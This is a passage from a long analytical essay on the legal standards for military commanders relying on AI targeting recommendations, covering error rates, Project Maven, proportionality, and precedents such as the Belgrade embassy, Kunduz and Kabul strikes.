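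The wrong-recommendation share can also change while the software stays the same. Suppose all but 3,000 of the fighters leave. The system still flags 90 per cent of those who remain, or 2,700 people, and 1 per cent of the civilians, or 9,700 as before. Civilians then make up about 78 per cent of the people flagged. An army that measured its system at the height of the fighting and kept using it after most of the fighters had left would be relying on a figure that was too low.

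Loosening the threshold adds people who are more likely to be civilians than the average for the whole list suggests. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the army had started from Wolf's strict threshold. It would have listed half the fighters, 15,000, along with about 150 civilians. Loosening the threshold until it produced the list in the table would add 12,000 fighters and some 9,550 civilians. Of the added names, 44 per cent are civilians, against 26 per cent for the list as a whole. A colonel who knows only the average will place too much trust in the names that barely qualify, so it would help her to know whether 87 is well above the threshold or just over it.

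### What a reviewer removes

Wolf measures a human reviewer's contribution by the detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer notices and rejects. In another invented case, 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewers with a detection rate of 30 per cent reject 30 of those and approve the other 70. If they also approve all 900 correct recommendations, the final list has 970 names. The review has reduced the share of civilians from 10 per cent to a little over 7 per cent, much less than one might assume on hearing that a human checks every target.

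The detection rate can also make reviewers look more skilled than they are. A reviewer who rejected 30 per cent of names at random would, on average, catch 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The army would strike fewer people, but the approved list would contain 630 fighters and 70 civilians, so one in ten would still be a civilian. To find out whether its reviewers have any skill, an army must also count the correct recommendations they reject. Wolf counts these on the other side of the comparison, as part of the military disadvantage of the check.

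A reviewer can look over some of the data behind a name and ask whether it seems right. Wolf calls this a plausibility test and thinks its success probably depends on the time available, the reviewer's training and working hours, and how far the system's workings can be understood. The reviewer can instead check a fact that the system has not used, which helps only if that fact can expose the system's mistake. The check that journalists described for Lavender, confirming that a target is male, would catch a woman on the list but would always pass the baker. Finding out who has had the phone since last month would reveal the error in his case, but would take an analyst some hours.

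### Measured in one place, used in another

A system's error rate measured in one place and time may not hold in another. Wolf describes training data in which the fighters come mostly from one ethnic group and the civilians from another. The software may learn to treat the first group's appearance or dress as a sign that someone is a fighter. If the army then moves to a region where the civilians also belong to that group, the system may flag many of them, and test results from the old region would not reveal the problem.

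The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) points out that parties to a conflict keep adapting their tactics to surprise each other, so training data can lose value quickly once fighting begins. If the rocket crews realise that changing phones often attracts attention, they will keep the same phones, and the feature will then pick out mostly civilians.

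The submission's annex makes 16 preliminary recommendations on decision support systems, and several are in effect instructions for keeping error rates known. Developers should test a system in conditions that imitate enemy deception and ordinary civilian behaviour, and consider how users are likely to interact with it, including the risk of automation bias. They should test it again whenever its function or intended use changes, or when it performs worse than expected in the field. They should tell users about the limits of the testing, for example that the system has run only in simulation. Armed forces should restrict each system to the tasks and contexts for which it has passed rigorous testing and review. After using it, they should examine how reliable the output was and how people responded to it, and they should have a procedure for suspending the system until it has been fixed and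 retested.

Under another recommendation, users must not treat the output of even a system with an excellent record as the sole basis for a legal assessment, and must cross-check it against all other intelligence reasonably available. A low error rate would therefore not excuse the colonel from opening the file about the phone. The recommendations are not binding, and they set no maximum error rate. But anyone who accepts them would have to tell her that if nobody has tested a system in this city, its score adds nothing to the name, though she can still give the name to her analysts as a lead.

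### The public figures for Project Maven

Public information about systems in use falls far short of these standards. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and it has since grown into the Maven Smart System. Journalists have published several accuracy figures for it, which at first seem to conflict.

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a report that the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week into its combat trials. Later accounts of the early models, from the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, are much less favourable. According to a review in Lawfare, special operators at first found the software useless and disconnected it, and its detections were wrong more than half the time, although one algorithm noticed a person hiding in bushes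 whom every human screener had missed. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a news summary, says the book puts the first models' accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. According to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Nordot, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, or 30 per cent in snow.

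All of these figures could be true at once. An algorithm might find 80 per cent of the vehicles in a video and still be wrong in most of its detections, if it also mistakes enough rocks for vehicles. The figures also come from different conditions and earlier versions of Maven, so they are poor evidence of how it performs today. More importantly for the law, they all measure whether Maven correctly identifies an object as a tank, a truck or a person. A tank is nearly always a military objective, but a truck may belong to a civilian. No published figure for Maven gives the share of its recommended targets that were civilian.

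The snow result is a good example of an error rate that did not hold under new conditions. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that when American forces applied Maven to Ukraine in February 2022, it was not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. The staff gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, and the system began to find Russian vehicles. This supports the view that software is quick to correct. But it also means that the army was using a different algorithm each morning, so any error rate from the day before applied to an algorithm it had already replaced. The ICRC's advice to re-test after every significant modification would be hard to follow at that pace.

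Manson also reported that planners argue for accepting more error at sea than on land. If commercial ships have had time to leave a stretch of ocean, almost everything still there is hostile, and an algorithm that detects a vessel without recognising it may be good enough. This is the base-rate calculation in reverse, since even a crude system lists few civilians where civilians are very rare. Over a city, the same algorithm would list many more.

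A change of purpose can also make old tests irrelevant. Assaad and Dorsey note in *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025) that Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and that operators who experimented with it later used it for targeting. An error that would only waste time in video analysis could kill someone in targeting. Many states accept a duty to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare before using them. Assaad and Dorsey argue that a system that passed such a review for one function needs a new one when its function changes.

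### Barisha and Somalia

The best-documented case of harm involving Maven is from the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, reconstructs it partly from Manson's book. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of their surveillance was focused on it. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat lost his right arm, and the two friends with him died. He told NPR that they were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but has never released the results.

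If Barakat's account is right, Barisha would count as a success in a test of Maven's detections, because the software correctly detected a vehicle when human observers had failed to do so. The error came afterwards, when somebody concluded that the people inside were hostile. The public accounts do not give the basis for that conclusion. An army that wanted to learn from the case would have to test the whole process, from the detection to the order to fire.

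Shabibi's investigation also looked for a pattern in Somalia, where Manson says the Americans introduced Maven in December 2017. Airwars compared alleged American strikes in the two years before and after that date. According to Bot Mutiny, the number of strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

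The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the greater number of strikes and 19 reflect more deaths per strike. Either change could have happened without any software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military was using private contractors more extensively. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not compare strikes that used Maven with those that did not, and according to the article, firm conclusions about AI's role are close to impossible.

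The study therefore cannot show that Maven caused any deaths in Somalia. It does count against the claim that the technology made targeting there more careful, because nothing in the figures suggests that it did. Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny reports no figures from the company to support this.

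The counts themselves are also hard to reconcile. Airwars works largely from local reports, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the data from before 2019, according to an archived version of Airwars' page *US Forces in Somalia*. That page gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007. The new study has at least 104 in four years, which suggests that it includes strikes with weaker attribution. The official figures are lower by an order of magnitude. The Intercept reported in February 2020 that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed in an air strike in April 2018.

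An error rate is only as reliable as the count of errors behind it. Almost any targeting method would look excellent if judged by the command's figure of two. Tests on old cases have the same problem, because they need a reliable record of who was a fighter. If that record comes from the intelligence that trained the system, the system will be scored as correct wherever it and the record share a mistake. Militaries have acknowledged too few errors to solve this problem. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi died when a strike hit a parked car a few metres from him, and Airwars wrote that an American admission about his death would be the first by any military of civilian harm from an AI-assisted strike.

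### Proof before deployment

In *Testing the Limits*, published in August 2026, Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey proposed that states should have to show they can use a system lawfully before they start using it. Independent auditors would examine the evidence, and enough of it would be published for the public to scrutinise. At present, the burden of proof is on critics, who have to produce evidence of harm after an army has started using a system.

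Shoker and Dorsey mainly propose testing the model together with its data and screens, the people using it, the chain of command and the pace of work. AI companies evaluate language models in static conditions, often to compare them with competitors' products, and do not include the law of war among the subjects they test when deciding whether a model is safe to sell. A model that does well in those tests may behave differently in a headquarters where officers have seconds for each of thousands of outputs. In the invented examples above, Shoker and Dorsey would measure the share of civilians among the 970 approved names, using real reviewers on a busy night, rather than among the 1,000 names the software proposed.

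Measurements of speed can easily take the place of measurements of error. The Pentagon reported that new AI tools for its planners had cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent during an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey reply that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. The Pentagon's centre for civilian protection, an obvious place to test accuracy, shrank from roughly 40 staff to nine during 2025.

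It is less clear how much proof is enough. Shoker and Dorsey name no acceptable error rate, and Dorsey and Assaad argue that no dataset could capture every aspect of a battlefield and that no simulation fully reproduces one. If so, nobody can prove before deployment how a system will perform in a particular war. An army could instead run the system alongside the existing human process for some weeks without acting on its recommendations, and check the names it produces against prisoners' statements and other evidence it never used. An army under attack may not have time for this, and the result would still need updating as the enemy adapted, but the trial would give the colonel an error rate measured in her own city.

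### Why ask this of software and not of informants?

No army knows the error rate of its informants, yet nobody concludes that commanders must ignore them. People who compare AI output with other intelligence can fairly ask why software should face a harder test. Wolf partly agrees, seeing no intrinsic reason why a method that uses AI should produce more errors than people working alone. An army that rejects an unmeasured system may be keeping a human process whose errors are also unmeasured. If analysts working by hand put 200 civilians on every list of 1,000 and the software would put 100, insisting on more tests leads to more civilian deaths.

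The people should be measured as well. The soldiers in the Maven comparison were, and knowing that they scored 84 per cent against the system's 60 is more useful to a commander than knowing either number alone. Requiring measurement also makes little sense for warnings. If an untested system reports that there may be children on the second floor, the colonel should send somebody to look, because a false alarm would delay her and perhaps lose her a target, while a false identification would kill the baker.

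Where the output is a reason to attack, though, the law supports treating software and informants differently. The duty to verify covers whatever is feasible. An army can test software on old cases, as the defenders' argument about track records assumes, but it cannot test an informant that way, so counting errors is a feasible precaution only for the software. Somebody also sets the software's threshold for listing a person. An army that lowers it from 90 to 80 has decided to put more civilians on the list, even if it has never worked out how many.

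## The case that reliance weakens the judgement the law requires

Suppose the army has met every demand of the stricter view. Auditors have tested both systems in the colonel's own city, and she knows how many recommended targets turn out to be civilians and how far off the casualty estimates usually are. A third group of legal scholars would still worry. Good information cannot settle whether four civilian deaths are too many to accept in order to kill one rocket commander. These scholars fear that an officer who works from scores and forecasts all day will gradually stop asking that question.

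The main proponents of this view are Dorsey, Taylor Woodcock, Marta Bo, Markus Gunneflo and Gregor Noll. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) draw on the reported Israeli use of such systems to argue that software can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions, even though a person still formally makes them.

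### Why "excessive" has no correct output

Whether the man in the apartment block is a rocket commander or a baker is a matter of fact, as is the number of people asleep in the building, even if nobody at headquarters knows the answers. Whether those people's deaths would be excessive is a value judgement that no sensor can supply. Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, so somebody has to decide how many other people's lives a pause in rocket fire is worth.

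A machine-learning system trained to judge excessiveness would have to learn from past examples that somebody had labelled. For identification, the labels could come from later evidence that a person was a fighter or a civilian. For excessiveness, the only available labels are the opinions of earlier commanders and lawyers, so the system would learn to predict what officers usually approve. If those officers were too permissive, the system would be too, and no later discovery could expose the error as it could a mistaken identification. The system would also judge each strike by its resemblance to others, although the law requires a decision on the particular strike.

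There is also a moral argument that whoever weighs lives should understand what a death means and be answerable for the decision, and that software meets neither condition. People who think that only the number of dead matters will not accept this. But the law gives it some support, because the duties in Article 57 fall on human planners and commanders. Dorsey adds that the assessment is meant to be difficult because of the stakes. A tool that makes it feel easy may therefore have removed effort that the commander is supposed to make under the law.

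Having the colonel sign off at the end does not answer the objection. If she approves the strike because 87 is above 80 and four is below five, she has only compared two pairs of numbers. Any weighing of lives against advantage happened earlier, when somebody set the thresholds at 80 and five, and it may not have happened then either.

Gunneflo and Noll (2023), in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, trace the problem to the proportionality rule itself. In their account, it has grown from a limited space for discretion into a "master norm" that helps lawyers accommodate new technologies as lawful. They argue that AI fits the rule especially well because proportionality thinking and AI both build on cost-benefit analysis and encourage people to quantify the world. They treat legal commentaries on proportionality as an analogue form of decision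 support. Dorsey wants to protect proportionality from calculation, but if Gunneflo and Noll are right, proportionality involved calculation before AI was introduced and would still involve it if AI were removed.

The proponents' claims about what software cannot do are less secure. Dorsey writes that algorithmic systems cannot cope with ambiguity, deception or incomplete intelligence because they process data deterministically. That poorly describes current machine learning, which mostly produces probabilities. Other versions of the argument rely on studies in which language models missed subtle, context-dependent meanings. By 2026, far more capable models had replaced the ones tested, so these studies are weak evidence about the software a headquarters would use now. General progress does not prove competence at this task either, since AI companies' own safety tests leave out the law of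 war.

A narrower version of the argument from context applies even to better models, because no model can take into account a fact that nobody has entered. The colonel may have heard by telephone, for example, that a ceasefire starts at noon, which would greatly reduce the value of killing the man at dawn. The argument from value does not depend on the models being weak, because a system that understood every detail of the case would still need to get its weights for lives and advantage from somewhere.

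### How a system can change a decision it does not make

Proponents also make several psychological claims, which need separate treatment because the evidence for them differs.

A short list of options can hide the alternatives. Suppose the display offers the colonel a large bomb now, with four expected deaths, or a smaller bomb now, with two expected deaths and less chance of killing the man. She chooses the smaller bomb and feels that she has been careful, but the display did not include waiting until he leaves, warning the neighbours or striking the garage where the rockets are. This mainly undermines precautions, because the duty to choose the least harmful means does little to protect civilians if the system never displays that means. Human staffs also brief commanders on only two or three courses of action, but she can ask a staff officer what he rejected and why, and many systems could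 not provide this information. Designers could reduce this problem by making the software record and display the options it discarded.

The categories that software uses can also shape how an officer sees a decision. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl describes a system designed to detect threats from the way people walk. If its training data contain few disabled people, it may flag a civilian who limps or uses an assistive device as a threat. An officer who shares the assumption behind the mistake is unlikely to notice it.

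Anchoring is the tendency of a first piece of information to pull later judgements towards it. Dorsey's example is a casualty estimate that staff produce during capabilities analysis and the commander sees before deciding. The colonel starts from an estimate of four. At two in the morning the drone films a family carrying suitcases into the block, and she raises the estimate to five or six. An officer who had not seen the first estimate might have asked why a family was moving in at that hour, guessed that the building had filled with displaced people, and estimated twelve. The order of a target list can have a similar effect, because the first name looks the most important. Anchoring is a familiar finding in psychology, but Dorsey presents its effect on commanders as a risk and reports no experiment that measured it.

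Skill may also fade with disuse. A commander who relies on software for more of her thinking, a habit psychologists call cognitive offloading, gets less practice at it. There is some evidence from medicine, where doctors in one study became worse at detecting cancer after relying on AI support. The comparison with targeting is imperfect because a doctor can learn from a biopsy whether a suspicion was right, whereas a commander never receives a result showing whether four deaths were excessive. Any decline in her judgement is therefore hard to measure. The claim is more convincing for skills that can be checked against results. Dorsey worries about the last phase of the targeting cycle, when staff find out what a strike did. Officers who lose the ability to compare expected harm with actual harm will plan the next attack badly, whatever their values.

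Finally, numbers can draw attention away from harms that are hard to count. In the Vietnam War, American officials used the Hamlet Evaluation System to turn reports about enemy presence and government control into ratings of progress in the countryside. The ratings rested on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports and missed much of what was happening in the villages, though they looked scientific. The McNamara fallacy, which critics named after the US defence secretary Robert McNamara, is the broader error of treating whatever one cannot measure as unimportant. The colonel could make the same error on a smaller scale, because her screen gives a figure for deaths but nothing for the families who will lose their homes or the children who will have trouble sleeping. She knows about these harms, but a figure is easier to put in a briefing and to defend afterwards.

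### The casualty cut-off value

The casualty cut-off value is the best historical example of a number changing the question that officers ask. During the Cold War, the US military began to call civilian harm "collateral damage" and developed methods for estimating it. These methods first focused on infrastructure and later forecast civilian deaths. Once a headquarters had such a forecast for every planned strike, it could use the number to decide who had to approve the strike.

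The American military lawyer Geoffrey Corn has explained that cut-off values for expected civilian deaths were meant to determine when a commander had to pass the decision upwards, not how much harm was lawful. The United States is usually said to have introduced the cut-off value in 2011, although thresholds of thirty deaths were reportedly in use during Operation Iraqi Freedom, which had ended by then, and in planning against Osama bin Laden. In the later campaign against Islamic State, the value varied with the type of target and how built-up the area was. It was sometimes zero, which meant that any strike expected to kill a civilian needed a senior officer's consent.

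The limit on what a commander may approve can easily differ from the limit the law sets. With a cut-off of five expected civilian deaths, the colonel has the authority to approve a strike on the group's van driver that is expected to kill four civilians, but the strike may be illegal because killing a driver brings so little military advantage. She has no authority to approve a strike on the group's supreme commander that is expected to kill six, although it may well be lawful.

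Commanders can come to treat a limit on their authority as an allowance. A commander whose estimate is four can approve the strike, while a colleague whose estimate is six has to explain the case to a general. After some months of this, "below five" may start to mean "acceptable". The colleague also has a reason to lower the estimate. Choosing a smaller bomb would be a good way to do that, but assuming that fewer people are at home would not.

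Even a specialist can describe the value this way. Dorsey calls it "a numerical threshold for acceptable civilian casualties" and says that a strike below it may go ahead without higher approval or further steps to ensure its legality. This misstates the value's purpose, because the duties to take precautions and to refuse excessive attacks apply in full to a strike with one expected death. It may still accurately describe what the value became, and it shows how naturally the second meaning replaces the first.

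By 2018 the Pentagon had removed the cut-off value from its doctrine, citing its ineffectiveness. Few details are public, so the removal does not prove that American commanders had treated the value as a permitted level of harm. A cut-off of zero also pushes junior commanders towards restraint, which counts against the critics' argument. A number can anchor judgement in either direction, depending on who sets it and how high. The practice continued elsewhere, and journalists have reported much higher values in Gaza.

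The cut-off value did not depend on AI. It supports the critics' claim that numbers influence judgement, but it weakens any suggestion that AI created the problem. Dorsey accepts that AI continues a long trend towards quantification, and identifies speed and scale as the new elements. In 2011 an analyst might have spent hours on the estimate for one building. A system that produces estimates for two hundred buildings could also mark those below the cut-off green, and a tired commander might then look only at the others.

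### What the critics would allow

Few of these writers want to keep software out of headquarters. Most would let the colonel use a system to learn that a school bus stops outside the block at seven, but not to get a recommendation that she treat the strike as proportionate. Even when she uses it only for facts like the bus stop, she should have a basic understanding of how the system works and be able to explain why she relied on it.

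They also want targeting, which armies usually try to speed up, to pause at certain points until a person has examined the intelligence and reached a view. The length of each pause would depend on what was at stake. To limit anchoring, the colonel could write down her own estimate, and the number of deaths she would accept, before seeing the software's figure. But if the rocket commander leaves at dawn, she may lose him by pausing.

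In the proposed training, officers would study what planners expected from past strikes and what happened to civilians, then discuss how a new case differs. The colonel might ask whether her strike is closer to the sniper on the porch or to the apartment building full of residents. Armies would record the same kinds of harm before and after each attack, so that if staff count injuries and lost homes after one attack, they also include them in the forecast for the next. Reasoning from past cases is roughly what the critics object to in machine learning, but they distinguish the training because an officer can say which feature of the new case matters and why, and a colleague can dispute it.

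Greipl writes that time limits and other rules that force people to engage with the output may help but are "unlikely to be sufficient", because assumptions enter a system long before anyone uses it. She sees more promise for AI in decisions above the tactical level, and in tools that help people handle their emotions under pressure.

### How consistent are unaided commanders?

However, the judgement these writers want to protect may not be very good. The philosopher Daniel Statman, the public policy scholar Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested it in *Unreliable protection* (2020). According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they asked 289 academic experts in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in two wartime scenarios. Neither the academics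 nor the officers reached reasonable agreement. The level of agreement among Americans differed markedly from that among non-Americans, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did.

The abstract of *Unreliable Protection* reports that the experts, both academics and officers, responded well to the factors that ought to matter, while the public did not. The experts seem to have understood that a more valuable target can justify more harm, without agreeing on how much more. Sulitzeanu-Kenan said the missing element was a coefficient for converting military value into a permitted number of deaths, and that nobody could say what it should be.

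This result is a problem for anyone who considers the reasonable commander a dependable safeguard. If the colonel refuses the strike and the officer on the next shift approves it, the neighbours' survival depends on who is on duty. But the result does not favour the software either. If every officer saw the same recommended limit of five, their answers would probably move closer together and look more reliable, although the limit might be an engineer's default setting. Because there is no correct answer to compare it with, their agreement would not be evidence that the limit is right.

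People also have biases. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch asked 2,204 participants in five experiments whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous enemy target if this would also kill a bystander. Few endorsed the bombing when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many did when nobody knew who the bystander was. The law, however, requires an attacker to treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian. Software that reminded the colonel of this presumption whenever it displayed an unidentified person might improve her judgement.

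The disagreement has led some researchers to look for safeguards elsewhere. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concluded that the rule should focus on the process before an attack and the investigation after it. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, proposed using virtue ethics, which looks to the character of the person deciding. Both suggestions fit fairly well with the critics' emphasis on deliberation and training, though accepting them means giving up the hope that good deliberation will lead everyone to the same answer.

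### Would numbers make the law more objective?

In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (2024), Tobias Vestner, a legal scholar at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, expects AI to make the law itself more precise. Vestner reasons that a program needs definite instructions, so an army that wants software to apply words such as "doubt", "feasible" and "excessive" has to turn them into parameters. For example, doubt might end at 80 per cent certainty that an object is a military target. A precaution might count as infeasible if it had less than a 20 per cent chance of preventing civilian harm and seriously hindered the operation. Vestner notes that this process began before AI, because armies already use collateral damage estimation, which has five fixed levels.

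Vestner thinks the new precision would spread. Commanders would get used to the definitions and apply them even without software, and allies who fight together might settle on common figures. Fixed levels of statistical certainty would then probably replace the reasonable commander standard. Much of this is a prediction about how armies will behave, and Vestner acknowledges that states may resist the change, since vague law leaves them more freedom.

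Researchers have already tried to model the weighing of harm and advantage. The Asser Institute's *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL* (2022) announced a model by Tomasz Zurek, Woodcock, Pacholska and Tom van Engers. One of the leading critics of automated proportionality and a co-author of the Israeli defence of the Gospel both worked on it. As Vestner describes it, the model weighs civilian deaths, injuries and damage against advantages such as ground gained, disruption of the enemy and protection of the attacker's own troops. It gives each value a numerical weight and also uses probabilities.

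A much simpler formula is enough to show what such a model can and cannot settle. Let *D* be the expected civilian deaths, *w* the weight of each death, *A* the value of killing the target and *p* the probability of succeeding. The strike passes if

*p* × *A* ≥ *w* × *D*.

For the colonel, *D* is 4. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and somebody has valued the rocket commander at 10, so the left side is 8. If *w* is 1, the right side is 4 and the strike passes. If *w* is 3, the right side is 12 and it fails. Two officers who disagreed about the strike will now disagree about *w*. The formula is useful for making their disagreement visible, and it would treat similar cases alike. But it does not determine which weight is correct, so the result is objective only in the sense that anyone who accepts the inputs must accept the answer.

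Vestner's figure for doubt has the same problem. Vestner argues that the threshold could never be lower than 50 per cent, since doubt would then outweigh certainty. But if an army adopted 51 per cent and its probabilities were accurate, up to 49 of every 100 people who only just met the threshold would be civilians, which would leave little of the presumption in their favour. At 80 per cent, up to one in five would still be civilians. A precise threshold can therefore be much worse for civilians than a vague one that cautious officers apply.

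Still, writing the numbers down would let outsiders challenge them, but only if armies publish them. Lawyers could then ask a government to defend a threshold of 80 per cent or a particular value of *w*, which they cannot do with a commander's private sense of proportion. Armies have revealed little about the nearest precedent, the casualty cut-off value.

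## How commanders who acted on wrong information have been judged

No court appears to have ruled on whether a commander could reasonably rely on an AI target recommendation. But prosecutors, judges and military reviewers have examined attacks in which officers acted on wrong information from other people. Their reasoning is the closest guide to how they would judge the colonel if she bombed the baker.

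The three views differ on whose care counts. On the permissive view, a commander can rely on the care taken by the analysts and testers behind the output, as long as nothing in front of her contradicts it. The stricter view requires the institution to have counted the system's errors and the commander to have learned the result. On the third view, the commander must still weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage herself, however careful the institution was. Article 57 does not settle whose care counts, because it places duties on planners as well as on the officer who approves the attack.

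### Belgrade: checks that repeated the error

On 7 May 1999, NATO aircraft attacked the Chinese embassy, killing three people. The crews believed it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, traced the mistake to one intelligence officer, who had the agency's street address but no map that showed the building. The officer worked out its position with a land-navigation technique that gives only approximate locations.

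Nobody questioned the method. Reviewers then compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had entered in a database, and the two matched. The committee called this process circular. None of the databases the reviewers used had the embassy's correct location. Very late in the process, an intelligence officer began to suspect that it was the wrong building, but the doubt never reached a senior manager who could have stopped the strike.

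The committee concluded that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to try to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The United States apologised and agreed to pay China $28 million and the victims and their families $4.5 million. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers.

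An officer who relied on another agency's software would probably cite this finding, but it is a weak precedent. The committee was advising on whether to open an investigation, worked mainly from public documents, and did not examine whether the senior leaders had any reason to distrust the databases.

### Kunduz: seven calls to one informant

The Kunduz air strike of 2009 depended largely on one human source. On 3 September, insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers in northern Afghanistan, which got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base. The European Court of Human Rights described what followed in *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021). An informant alerted the base at about eight in the evening. Shortly after midnight, a surveillance aircraft found the tankers and sent back video showing them with several vehicles and many people nearby. The informant reported that armed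 insurgents were emptying the tankers and that no civilians were there. In fact, the insurgents had enlisted villagers to siphon off the fuel.

The aircraft ran low on fuel and left at 12.48. When a sergeant asked for a replacement, headquarters replied that it could send one only if troops were in contact with the enemy. The base's commander, whom the judgment calls Colonel K., declared that they were, although there had been no contact. Two American F-15s arrived at about 1.10. Their pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to disperse the crowd, but Colonel K. refused. The informant again reported that only insurgents were present, and the aircraft dropped two 500-pound bombs at 1.49. The dead included Abdul Hanan's two sons, who were 12 and 8.

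Nobody has established the full toll. *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*, Rešlová's case study for an ICRC casebook, reproduces several estimates. The German federal prosecutor thought about 50 people had probably been killed or injured, most of them Taliban. An Afghan commission counted 30 civilians among 99 dead, and the UN mission in Afghanistan counted 74 dead civilians.

The prosecutor closed the criminal case in April 2010, concluding that Colonel K. sincerely believed that everyone at the tankers was an insurgent and had good grounds for believing it. The informant had been reliable a few days earlier, and a captain had made at least seven calls to check that no civilians were present. The informant's account matched the video, and the nearest village was at least 850 metres away. It was the middle of the night in an insurgent stronghold, and there were intelligence warnings of an attack on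 the base with vehicles full of explosives. The prosecutor considered that there was no time for further reconnaissance.

The corroboration was weaker than this list suggests. The video confirmed that there were tankers, vehicles and people where the informant had put them. But the prosecutor accepted that clothing did not distinguish the Taliban from civilians, so the video could not show whether the people were civilians, which mattered most. The seven calls also added little, because they all went to the same informant. If the informant was mistaken or lying at half past twelve, asking again at half past one was unlikely to reveal it. Running the same query through the same software seven times would add little for the same reason.

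A German parliamentary inquiry was more critical. It concluded in 2011 that Colonel K. had made procedural mistakes and partly violated NATO's rules of engagement, which the prosecutor had set aside because they protected civilians more than the law required. The inquiry found that Colonel K. had acted to the best of his knowledge to protect his soldiers, but that, on the information available to the inquiry, the strike was not proportionate and should not have been ordered. The prosecutor had examined reports written after the strike and records of the inquiry's hearings, but judged Colonel K. by what he believed and could have expected when he gave the order.

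Hanan then took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights. The judges considered only whether Germany had investigated the deaths properly, and in 2021 they held that it had. They did not decide whether the strike was lawful. They thought Colonel K. should not have taken part in interviews about his own strike, but found that the prosecutor had thoroughly and reliably established the facts, including how the target was verified.

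### Kabul: eight hours of watching the wrong man

On 29 August 2021, American forces killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine members of his family, including seven children, in a drone strike in Kabul. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and intelligence reports warned of another attack, this one involving a white Toyota Corolla. Drone crews followed Ahmadi's car, also a white Corolla, for about eight hours after it stopped near a building that analysts linked to the local branch of Islamic State. They saw men load containers of water, which they mistook for explosives. A general first described the attack as a "righteous strike", and the Pentagon admitted its mistake nearly three weeks later.

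In a review presented that November, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, found no violation of the law of war and called the strike an honest mistake. He attributed it to a combination of execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch, but Said considered this hard to notice without looking for it. He recommended, among other things, giving someone the job of challenging the strike team's interpretation. In December the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anyone.

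Said's inquiry was internal, and military reviewers have an obvious interest in concluding that mistakes were honest, but its diagnosis is still useful. Analysts interpreted each new piece of video in light of the original suspicion, so each piece seemed to corroborate it. If a display had labelled Ahmadi a suspect with a score of 87, the label could have biased their interpretation in the same way.

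### What investigators look for

In these cases investigators considered how reliable the source had been, whether anything independent supported it, whether anyone had noticed contrary signs, and how much time the attackers had. (The strikes on Hawija in 2015 and Mosul in 2017 raise a different problem, since the disputes there concern expected harm more than the identity of the target.)

A source's reliability depends on what is being claimed. An informant who has been right about where insurgents are may be much less able to tell which people nearby are farmers. The same would apply to the colonel's system, which might find phones very accurately but be poor at identifying who is carrying them.

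Corroboration matters most when it could have proved the belief wrong. In Belgrade, a current map showing the embassy would have revealed the error, but the matching coordinates could not. In Kunduz, a low pass over the tankers as a warning might also have shown how the crowd reacted, but the prosecutor reasoned that a warning could have allowed the fighters to escape. That risk was a real military disadvantage, but without the pass the commander lost both a precaution and a possible source of information.

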